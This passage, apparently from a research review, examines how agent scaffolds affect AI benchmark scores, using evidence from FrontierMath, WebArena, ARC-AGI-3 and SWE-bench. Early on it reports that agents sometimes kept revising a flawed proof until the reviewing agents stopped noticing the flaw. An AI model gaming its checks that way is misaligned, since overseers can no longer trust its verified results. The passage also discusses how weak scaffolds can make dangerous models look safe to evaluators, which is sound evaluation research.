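Some of the most impressive gains come from systems that work for hours or days. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system in which a coordinating agent runs several lines of work in parallel. Other agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs, and reviewers send back flawed arguments. Epoch AI tested the system on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest section. Epoch's staff entered the problems, so the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of its agents, had scored 19%.

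The compute was far from equal. Epoch normally gives a model a Python interpreter and a strict token limit, while Google's co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem with no limit on tokens or model calls. It could also use Gemini Deep Think, a separate Google reasoning system, to find proofs. On Google's own set of 100 research problems, the co-mathematician also beat Deep Think, but Deep Think got only a single call. Nobody gave Gemini 3.1 Pro equal compute for repeated attempts and a vote, so it's unclear how much the organisation of the agents added.

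Its developers do give examples where particular parts helped. In a problem about tilings, the system turned the main question into a logic puzzle and solved that with an existing program, while the models alone looked for a purely theoretical solution. In a combinatorics problem, the reviewers caught logical errors similar to those the other models had made. But reviewers could also make things worse. Sometimes an agent that couldn't fix a flawed argument kept revising it until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw. In other cases, the agents never agreed and kept revising endlessly.

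*Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, 2026) makes a similar case for a scaffold in which a planner sets out the work, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator grades it against written criteria. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) gives the figures for one request to build a game. A single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to produce a game that didn't work, while the multi-agent scaffold took six hours and $200 to produce one that did.

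The second game cost 22 times as much as the first. For the same $200, Anthropic could have asked the single agent for 22 games, or told it to keep testing and repairing one. One game from each approach is also little evidence of how often either succeeds. The comparison does show that the multi-agent scaffold can turn a large budget into working software, which a single agent can't do if it stops after 20 minutes. This benefit may shrink with newer models. According to Nextpoint's summary of Anthropic's post, both games came from Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic used a simplified scaffold with Opus 4.6.

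### Why these results conflict with the null results

Well-made scaffolds tend to do about equally well on average, but a poor one can do much worse, which explains much of the conflict between studies. Liu and Han, who found almost no difference between Claude Code and a simple loop, tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on code repairs. Their three scaffolds finished within 2 points of each other on the larger set of tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested the same model, also on code repairs, and found a 10-point gap, but only because they included weaker scaffolds. Their best three were also about 2 points apart. In Harness-Bench, the averages of the five leading scaffolds range only from 65.3 to 66.3.

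Weaker models seem to suffer more from a poor scaffold. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Ramp, a company that sells software to businesses, found a similar pattern when it compared agents in their own scaffolds with the same models in a generic one that offered only a command line. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, picks out the largest and smallest losses:

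| Model | General ability score | Own scaffold | Generic scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% |

There is reason for some caution about Ramp's figures. micjm, a blogger who already doubted that scaffolds matter much, suspects Ramp published them to attract attention to its business. Across 13 models, general ability explained only 30% of the variation in losses, and the relationship just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same ability score, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. The pattern also doesn't hold for Starace's harder questions or for CORE-Bench, where one of the strongest models gained the most. A strong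 model is probably better at working around a missing tool, but that won't help if the scaffold stops it from using its abilities.

Some models may suit particular scaffolds because their developers trained them that way. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with OpenAI's own Codex on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. They treat this as an observation, since a leaderboard is not a controlled experiment. But GPT-5 also did worse in a simple loop than in the more elaborate Triframe in METR's preliminary measurements, so it may have needed more support than other models.

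Scaffolds also have large effects when the context window is short. Gertler and colleagues cite Lewis's small-window result as evidence that scaffolds matter, but the gain in that result disappeared with a large window.

Some impressive ratios come from single runs on small sets of tasks and mean little. Gertler and colleagues also cite a benchmark called SWE-Bench Mobile, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor, a commercial coding agent. They call this a sixfold difference, but with 50 tasks it is one success against six. Even if Cursor solved the same task as OpenCode plus five more, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

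The type of task probably also matters. Most of the null results come from code repair, where a command line gives an agent nearly everything it needs. GAIA's questions depend more on how well the agent can search the web. Building a whole application or working on a mathematics problem for two days gives an agent many more chances to go wrong, so planning and review can help more. But the budgets were also least equal on these tasks, and it would take a comparison at equal cost to tell whether the type of task or the budget explains the results.

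### Safety tests with a poor scaffold

Sceptics who say that elaborate scaffolds add little are comparing them with a good simple scaffold, which an evaluator may not have. An evaluator using CORE-Agent would have scored Opus 4.5 at 42%, while people using Claude Code, which already existed when the model was released, could get 78%. If the task had been dangerous, the evaluator could have judged the model safe because the test used a weak scaffold.

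An evaluator can find many of these faults in an agent's logs, including patches that won't apply, requests for tools that don't exist and outputs that vanish before the model reads them. Starace also recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which costs little and can show that a score depends heavily on the first scaffold. If the two scores agree, both may still be too low. Claude Code's first result on CORE-Bench was 17 points below the corrected one, and people found the errors only by reading the answers that the grader had rejected.

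## Leaderboard gains tested outside the leaderboard

A poor scaffold or a faulty grader can make a model look worse than it is. Leaderboards can also overstate the value of a scaffold that scores well on a benchmark but helps little with other work. Its builders may have written rules for the benchmark's tasks, or tried many versions on the test tasks and kept one that scored highest by luck. The agent may have found the answers online, or the grader may have counted some failures as successes. All of this can happen without dishonesty, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell it apart from a better design.

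Kapoor and colleagues consider this a more serious problem for agents than a model having seen the test questions during training, because a builder can program answers directly into a scaffold, while a model may not remember what it saw. Most agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, and a scaffold with a lookup table of answers could in principle score 100% on many of these benchmarks.

### STeP and WebArena

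WebArena is a benchmark for agents that use the web. It has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit, GitLab and an online shop. In one task, the agent has to post a question in a Reddit forum about New York City. In 2024 the top agent on its leaderboard, STeP, scored 35.8%. That was more than double the best score in the paper that introduced WebArena, and over 10 points ahead of the next-best agent.

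Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP has hard-coded policies for specific tasks in WebArena. For example, several tasks involve opening a user's profile on WebArena's copy of Reddit. STeP adds "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address, so the model doesn't have to work out how to find the page. This works only while the site keeps that form of address. WebArena's copies don't change the way real websites do, so this weakness can't show up in the benchmark results. An agent may also need dozens of such policies for one task. If each had a 1% chance of failing after a redesign, 30 of them would all work only about 74% of the time.

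STeP's evaluation also marked some failed tasks as correct and left out eight tasks. However, the copy of Reddit limits how often an agent can post, so running the posting tasks one after another made them more likely to fail.

STeP's developers, unlike WebArena's, wanted to build policies that an agent could combine to carry out a fixed set of tasks known in advance. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the design makes sense for that purpose, and a company that needs the same few jobs done repeatedly on its own website might want such an agent. But the leaderboard would mislead someone choosing an agent for unfamiliar websites. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to do drastically worse on new sites, where none of its policies would apply. They couldn't test this on WebArena because it has no held-out tasks.

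### Held-out tasks for different claims

Broader claims about an agent need to be tested on less familiar tasks. Kapoor and colleagues therefore sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each benchmark held out the right kind of material for its level.

| What the benchmark is meant to test | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that do |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions, such as US school maths problems | More problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
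| One task under changing conditions, such as booking a flight | Cases where conditions differ, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Different tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any field | Different fields | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though Kapoor and colleagues also passed those whose developers said they intended to add suitable tasks. Seven had no held-out tasks and no stated plan to add any. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level the developers had in mind, so another reader might classify some benchmarks differently. The survey is from 2024, and newer benchmarks may do better.

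CORE-Agent's results on papers its builders hadn't studied show whether its hints help reproduce other papers from the same site, but not whether they help with other work. Even a claim limited to similar tasks can be wrong if the builders choose among many versions of a scaffold using too few tasks, as Gideoni and colleagues found with scaffolds for AIME problems.

### Fixes fetched from the web

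The fix for each bug in SWE-bench Verified is published online. Liu and Han blocked web access in their main comparison because, in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

The models could have solved many of the tasks anyway, so 71% of the attempts wouldn't necessarily have failed otherwise. But a comparison between scaffolds is hard to trust if one of them searches the web more often. Adding a search tool could raise the score without making the agent any better at repairing new bugs that have no published fix. Blocking the web isn't always enough, because Zheng and colleagues found that the fixes may also be in the version histories supplied with the tasks.

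### Scaffolds moved to other models

A more direct way to test transfer is to improve a scaffold with one model and then run it with another. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) did this with scaffolds that coding agents had improved. The coding agent read the scaffold's code and failure logs, changed the code, and tested the new version. It could run up to eight evaluations, and the researchers kept the best version. During this process, the scaffold always used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model.

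Ursekar and colleagues summarised 105 of these runs in a March 2026 blog post, and their conference paper adds 15 more that used an outside method. The best setup raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50% to 61%. Almost all the gain came from tasks that depend on tools, such as those in GAIA. Scores on GPQA's science questions and the MATH problems hardly moved, even with up to 32 evaluations.

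Ursekar and colleagues then replaced GPT-4.1 mini with other models in some of the best scaffolds. The table shows the results for scaffolds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had improved. TAU-Bench Retail tests an agent that handles customer requests for an online shop, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Benchmark | Gain with GPT-4.1 mini, in points | Change with other models, in points |
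|---|---|---|
| TAU-Bench Retail | +34 | GPT-4.1 +24, Claude Sonnet 4.5 +22 |
| GAIA | +13 | Qwen3-4B +8, GPT-4.1 +7, Qwen3-30B +5, Gemini 2.5 Flash −6 |
| SimpleQA | +11 | GPT-4.1 +2, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0 |
| GPQA | +5 | Qwen3-30B +4, GPT-4.1 +2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 −5, Qwen3-4B −7 |

In March, Ursekar and colleagues described transfer between models as "fragile", but these results are mixed. About two-thirds of the large gain on the shop tasks remained with both new models, one of them from another company. Most of the smaller gain on SimpleQA disappeared. The changes on GPQA amount to a few questions out of 100 and may be due to chance. Ursekar and colleagues didn't repeat the evaluations to measure how much scores vary by chance.

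Some shrinkage was also to be expected because the scaffolds in the table were the best of three runs. On the shop tasks, the three runs gained an average of only 13 points. Scaffolds improved by GPT-5.2-Codex mostly did slightly worse on GAIA and the shop tasks when moved to other models, but they had hardly helped GPT-4.1 mini on those tasks in the first place.

Transfer between tasks was also uneven. In a separate experiment, the coding agents improved two scaffolds on GAIA questions, and the researchers also tested the results on SimpleQA and on 890 search questions from the FACTS benchmark. The best versions of the simpler scaffold, which started with four tools and a 25-line prompt, gained 11.5 points on GAIA, 10.5 on FACTS and 13.3 on SimpleQA. The best versions of the more sophisticated scaffold gained 6.9, 5.6 and 4.5 points respectively. Improving a scaffold on one set of questions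 can therefore help with similar ones, and there is more to gain when the scaffold starts out simple.

But these are the best results on each benchmark, and they may come from different versions. One version of the simpler scaffold gained almost 6 points on GAIA but lost 18 on SimpleQA. The coding agent had added a tool that verified answers in several steps, which helped on questions that combine several facts but hurt performance on simple ones.

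For Terminal-Bench 2, Ursekar and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to improve a scaffold and to score it. The best of three runs raised the number solved from 27 to 33, but that gain doesn't show whether the changes would help on other tasks. The logs are better evidence, because two of the runs independently found a bug in how the scaffold read the model's tool calls, and fixing it ought to help on almost any task. The bug had caused 11 of the scaffold's 41 crashes. Yet one of those two runs still ended with 27 tasks solved, because its other changes had broken as many tasks as they fixed.

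Models can also depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another. Models without that fine-tuning varied far less across scaffolds.

### ARC-AGI-3 and purpose-built scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. An agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out what its actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all of the games without having seen them before, while the best model at launch in March 2026 scored 0.5%.

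The score rewards economy as well as success. If a strong human player needed h actions for a level and the agent needed a, the agent scores

(h / a)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 therefore scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, and reasoning and running code are free. A scaffold that lets a model work out its moves in code first can therefore improve the score without a penalty for the extra computation.

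There are 25 public games, which are easier, and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are "semi-private", which means the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks. The other half are for its competition. The foundation made the hidden games unlike the public ones because it believes developers' models had learned its two earlier benchmarks from large numbers of similar tasks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used those benchmarks' number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

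The foundation released a scaffold to show how little a public score proves. It scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves recorded from people, which makes it a lookup table of the kind Kapoor and colleagues described.

The foundation also hired researchers to build general scaffolds with access to only three of the public games, then tested them on all 25. One of these scaffolds, the Duke harness, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of TR87 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, Opus scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concludes that performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

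The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the 97.1% was also a success on a game they hadn't seen. The scaffold carried over completely to one game and not at all to the other, and two games are too few to tell which outcome is more typical.

A small open model later won the first milestone prize in the foundation's competition, which tests entries on hidden games. The model plays by writing and running Python, an approach ARC Prize compares to the Duke harness. Winning shows only that the entry beat its rivals, and its score could still have been low.

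Near-perfect scores on the public games have since become common, but they should be given little weight. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports scores close to the maximum but limits the claim to the public set. Its researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the models, but some of the models were released after the games and might have recognised them anyway. *Schema* (2026) also uses the public games because the rest aren't released for general academic use.

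Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, advertises a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The official score comes from the semi-private games, while Strands' score probably comes from the public ones. If so, the difference between the scores doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold.

### Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%

The official ARC-AGI-3 test originally used a single minimal scaffold for every model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to that scaffold. After each move, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some short notes, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part.

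OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted this kind of change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair. The headline's claim compares a score of 38.3% on the public games with one of 30.2% on the harder semi-private games, so it doesn't establish which model is better.

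In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal scaffold that carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

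| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The adapter made a large difference at every reasoning level and always cost less. On games that both scaffolds solved, it used 49% fewer tokens. How hard the model reasoned before each move mattered a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with its private reasoning switched off puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which that harness keeps.

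This gain is more general than the Duke harness's in that nobody designed the settings for these games, and the test used games that the public can't see. OpenAI also says that other public benchmarks, which it doesn't name, had underestimated its models by dropping their reasoning. So the settings would probably help with other work where the model has to learn over many turns. They would do nothing for a question that takes one turn, and little for an agent whose scaffold already keeps its reasoning and manages its history.

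The size of the gain therefore depends on how weak the Standard harness is, much as Lewis's method of shortening the history helped only when the context window was small. ARC Prize keeps the weaker scaffold because it thinks a generally intelligent system should manage with only its own notes, and because using the same interface for every company makes models easier to compare. But the adapter's score is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what users can do with Astra.

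Much of the gain still comes from the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly points out that news reports, including TNW's own, had wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. But Astra, the newer model, still scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol had reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, so the same settings help far more when a model can use what it remembers.

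### Signs that a gain will carry over

Changes that remove an obstacle are the most likely to transfer. A model that loses its own reasoning, or a scaffold that parses tool calls incorrectly, will have trouble with many kinds of work, so fixing either problem should help with many kinds too. Knowledge of the tasks, such as STeP's web addresses or CORE-Agent's advice about PDFs, carries over only as far as the new tasks resemble the old ones. The effects of changing how an agent plans or checks its work are the hardest to predict. The verification tool in *VeRO* helped on one question-answering set and hurt on another.

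A paper usually contains enough detail to judge whether its gain is specific to the benchmark. The prompts and code reveal more than the description of the design. If they name the benchmark's websites, file formats or typical mistakes, the score applies to that benchmark. It also matters which tasks the builders had seen and how many versions they tried before reporting one. A gain measured on the tasks used for tuning, like the six extra Terminal-Bench tasks, is not evidence that the scaffold helps on other tasks.

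Results with a second model are useful if the first gain was too large to be noise. The old and new scaffolds should have had the same web access and the same information about the task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, which runs ARC-AGI-3 and Terminal-Bench through one common interface, treats even a changed game description or a missing image as a different environment.

A scaffold that fails these checks can still be dangerous, because an attacker with a single target could write policies for that target, as STeP's developers did for WebArena.

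## Released models followed over time

The most direct way to measure how much a model gains after release is to keep the model fixed and record its score as people improve its scaffold. Few researchers have tried this. Two recent studies come close, and neither found that months of work on a coding agent clearly raised its success rate. Earlier models gained much more, though mostly from scaffolds that gave them tools for the first time.

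### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

Qwen Code is Alibaba's open-source coding agent. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of it with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. They hosted the model on their own server, so nobody could update it during the study. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with ten minutes per attempt.

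The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with scores ranging from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest scored highest. Later releases did slightly better, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant (rank correlation 0.208, p = 0.231). Token use rose 71%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The opening prompt grew by about 8%, and the model took 18% more turns, each of which resends the whole history.

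Some of the variation between releases was due to chance. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of the tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in a release's average score. The scores of 35 identical releases would therefore typically spread over about 10 points, compared with the 16 points observed. Ben Sghaier and colleagues overstate the case when they take the agreement between runs as a guarantee that the fluctuations came from changes to the scaffold. But some of the changes clearly affected the agent, since the share of tasks for which it produced a patch ranged from 52% to 94% across releases.

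The study could also have missed a modest gain. If the releases varied by about 4 points around a steady upward trend, the total rise would have had to be about 7 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The ten-minute limit may also have hurt later releases, because an agent that takes more turns is more likely to run out of time. The study is still good evidence against a large gain over those months, at least with this model.

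Much of the development work had little to do with solving more tasks. The largest change in the study added 14,550 lines, mostly to restructure how the program handles streams of input and output. Another added 4,740 lines so that people could use the program in other languages. Both arrived in version 0.3.0, which used more than twice as many tokens per task as the previous version. Its success rate rose from 26% to 33%, though a jump of that size between two releases could be partly luck. An earlier update rewrote the search tools and changed how the agent showed their output to the model. Token use rose by 52%, while the success rate stayed at 26%.

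New features may still have helped a little. Of the 35 releases, those with a larger share of new features tended to score higher (rank correlation of 0.438), though they also used more tokens.

### A new model in a year-old scaffold

Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard tasks in two versions of Claude Code, one from 1 September 2025 and one from a year later. The model solved 34 tasks in the older version and 35, 35 and 36 in three runs of the newer one. An attempt cost $0.73 in the older version and between $1.51 and $1.83 in the newer one. The older version was cheaper mostly because it left extended thinking, the model's written reasoning before it acts, off by default.

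A year of development and the extra reasoning together added at most two solved tasks, a difference that a rerun alone might produce. However, Liu and Han ran the old version only once, and 45 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points.

The experiment also tests an old scaffold with a new model, while the worry about post-release gains is that new scaffolds will improve old models. Opus 5 may not need help that a 2025 model would have needed. The result is more reassuring for evaluators who are slow to update their software, since a year-old scaffold would have given them nearly the right score for Opus 5 on these tasks.

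METR (2026) began testing Claude Code in April 2025, and the results support the same conclusion. Claude Code continued to be developed, but it never clearly outperformed METR's own scaffolds in these tests. The models and the task suite changed between tests, so this isn't a controlled series.

### The large early gains

On SWE-bench Lite, by contrast, GPT-4's score rose from 2.7% with an early retrieval pipeline to 28.3% with a later scaffold called CodeR, according to figures cited by Gertler and colleagues. That is a rise from about 8 to 85 of the benchmark's 300 tasks. A retrieval pipeline searches the project for files that seem relevant and puts them into the prompt. The model then has to write a patch without exploring further or running code. CodeR divides the work among several agents that can explore the project and run code.

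SWE-agent, a loop with tools designed for code repair, scored about 18% with GPT-4 on the same benchmark. So roughly 15 of the 26 points came from letting the model explore and run code in a loop, and CodeR added about 10 more. Only those 10 points are evidence of an elaborate scaffold beating a simpler one on the same model, and the comparison doesn't control for spending.

Web browsing provides stronger evidence that an old model can gain a lot from a scaffold. In results that Guo and colleagues collected on WebArena, GPT-4o scored 13.1% without a scaffold, 31.4% in BrowserGym (a common interface for comparing models on web tasks), and 54.6% in WebOperator, a specialised scaffold. With WebOperator, GPT-4o therefore did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 18 months later and scored 51.2% in BrowserGym.

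BrowserGym and WebOperator both let the model use websites, so a bare-model baseline can't explain the 23-point gap between them. But the two systems may have had very different budgets for searching and retrying. Builders can also fit a scaffold to WebArena's websites, as STeP's developers did. GPT-4o might gain much less on websites that WebOperator's builders had not studied.

### Whether newer models gain less

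On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between scaffolds seems to have narrowed as models improved. It had to narrow somewhat, because a model that already solves 75% of the tasks has less room to gain than one that solves 25%. Comparing odds is a partial remedy. If a scaffold solves a share p of the tasks, its odds of success are p / (1 − p). The odds ratio between a better scaffold with score p₂ and a worse one with score p₁ is

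[p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

GPT-4o scored 23.2% in its worst scaffold and 38.8% in its best. Those scores correspond to odds of 0.30 and 0.63, a ratio of 2.1. The table shows the odds ratios for the other ranges that Guo and colleagues report.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 points | 2.1 |
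| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 points | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% (SWE-agent with extra tools) | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 4.4 points | 1.3 |

If limited room for improvement were the whole explanation, the odds ratio should have stayed at about 2. Starting from 73.2%, a ratio of 2.1 would have put the best scaffold at about 85% instead of 77.6%. So on this benchmark, the choice of scaffold seems to have mattered less for the newer models.

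Most of these figures came from the teams that built the scaffolds or the models, and nobody ran all the tests under the same conditions. The last row also mixes two models, since the 73.2% belongs to Opus 4 and the 77.6% to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 alone ranged from 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent to 80.9% in Anthropic's own scaffold, which also gives an odds ratio of 1.3. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet row may mix two versions, because Anthropic released two under that name in 2024.

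The ranges for the older models are at least consistent with other sources. *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 23.0% to 38.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33.6% to 53.0%, each across four scaffolds. But a range depends only on its highest and lowest results. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) puts the typical score of seven GPT-4o entries at 27%, so most entries scored much closer to the bottom of the range than the top.

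Newer benchmarks give less reason to think that the effect of scaffolds is disappearing. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three recent models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on 642 coding tasks:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 1.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.8 |
| Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | 2.1 |

Kimi K3's gap is only about 11 tasks and could be largely luck. Inkling's 7.5-point gap is as large as GPT-4o's in relative terms. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. When models solve almost every task, a small gap in points can mean a sizeable relative difference in how often they fail.

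The gaps on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are large in points too. Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models that appeared on its leaderboard in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness, an odds ratio of 2.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in TongAgents, a ratio of 2.8.

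Each leaderboard entry attempts every task five times, so these gaps are too large to be mostly chance. The narrowing on SWE-bench Verified may therefore have more to do with that kind of task than with newer models in general. The gaps could still overstate what a user would gain elsewhere, because builders can tune a scaffold to the benchmark and don't have to use the same number of tokens. Meta-Harness sent a median of 755,000 input tokens per attempt, more than nine times as many as Terminus 2, a plainer scaffold that scored 62.9% with the same model.

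### Improving the scaffold or waiting for a new model

Model upgrades have usually added more than scaffold changes. With mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scored 76.8% with the same scaffold, a gain of 24 points (an odds ratio of 3.0). Switching Opus 4.5 from mini-SWE-agent to Anthropic's own scaffold added about 4 points.

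Dividing the logarithms of the odds ratios gives a rough comparison of the gains from scaffolds and models. The better scaffold helped about a quarter as much as the model upgrade, which equals about two months of progress at that pace. For GPT-4o, the gap between the worst and best scaffolds would equal about six months. These estimates assume that models improved steadily and that a given odds ratio means the same thing at every level of ability, so they show only the order of magnitude.

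Results on Terminal-Bench are similar, though the scaffold matters more. With the Terminus 2 scaffold, the score rose from 35.2% with GPT-5 to 64.7% with GPT-5.3-Codex, a newer model specialised for coding. Switching from Terminus 2 to the best scaffold raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score to 78.4%, a gain about half as large as that from the model upgrade.

In METR's 2024 experiment, months of scaffold development added 8 points to GPT-4's score, compared with the 26 points METR credited to OpenAI's fine-tuning. Moving METR's best scaffold from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added about as much as that fine-tuning. The scaffold development therefore added about a third as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

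METR could also easily have made GPT-4 look worse by using a different scaffold. It ran the same model in an AutoGPT release and in a common implementation of the simple loop, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic loop. Further work on METR's loop therefore had less to fix.

These comparisons help predict what people will do. Someone who wants a more capable agent will often get further by switching to the newest model than by rebuilding the scaffold around an old one. A safety margin is still needed, because the old model remains attractive to people who want to misuse it if its weights are public or if the developer restricts access to the newer one.

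### Larger budgets and further training

A fixed model's score can also rise when it is run with more compute. *Satori-SWE* lists several open models that made many attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, with a selection method picking one patch to submit. SWE-Gym-32B rose from 20.6% with a single attempt to 32.0% with 16. Satori-SWE-32B rose from 35.8% to 38.9% with ten attempts and 41.6% with 50. Llama3-SWE-RL-70B gained only 4 points from going from 80 attempts to 500.

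These gains are as large as many of those reported for new scaffolds, but each further point takes more computing time than the last. The gains also depend on the selection method. A builder who trains a second model to choose among patches has added more than computing time, as METR did when it trained a model to rate GPT-4's actions.

Letting a single attempt run longer may achieve almost nothing, as METR found when it quadrupled the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. In METR's 2024 experiment, GPT-4's success had levelled off by the 500,000-token limit. An agent that submits its answer early doesn't use a larger allowance, and one that is stuck may only repeat itself. In Ben Sghaier and colleagues' study, failed attempts used 2.7 times as many tokens as successful ones.

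An evaluator who finds that a longer run doesn't help therefore still has to try running the agent more times. With a reliable test for correct answers, repeated attempts can raise the success rate much further than these selected patches suggest, as Brown and colleagues' results with DeepSeek's model showed.

Further training had a larger measured effect than scaffolding in METR's experiment, but it is harder for outsiders to do. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which it thought was probably less effective than changing all of the model's weights, as OpenAI could. Publishing a model's weights removes that restriction, so results for closed models may underestimate how much further training can improve an open one.

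### Measured gains against the estimates

The estimates by Davidson and colleagues put the best enhancements at the equivalent of 5 to 30 times more training compute, in Aschenbrenner's summary. METR's results allow a rough comparison. GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, and moving between them was worth about 26 points on METR's tasks. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, METR's 8 points were worth

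10^(8/26) ≈ 2

or a doubling of training compute. OpenAI's fine-tuning would be worth about a factor of ten on the same scale.

This calculation relies on a line through two models that differ in more than compute, and the 8-point gain was not significant. METR also built its scaffold mainly for GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 Turbo might have scored higher with equal effort. If the true gap between the models were 16 points instead of 26, the scaffold would be equivalent to about 3 times as much compute. That is still below the range of 5 to 30, though all outsiders together might achieve more than one team did.

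A forecast from early 2025 gives a more direct check. According to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, researchers predicted that at the beginning of 2026, agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%, a gap of 33 points. Opus 4.5, released shortly before that date, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 80.9% in Anthropic's own scaffold, a gap of 4.1 points.

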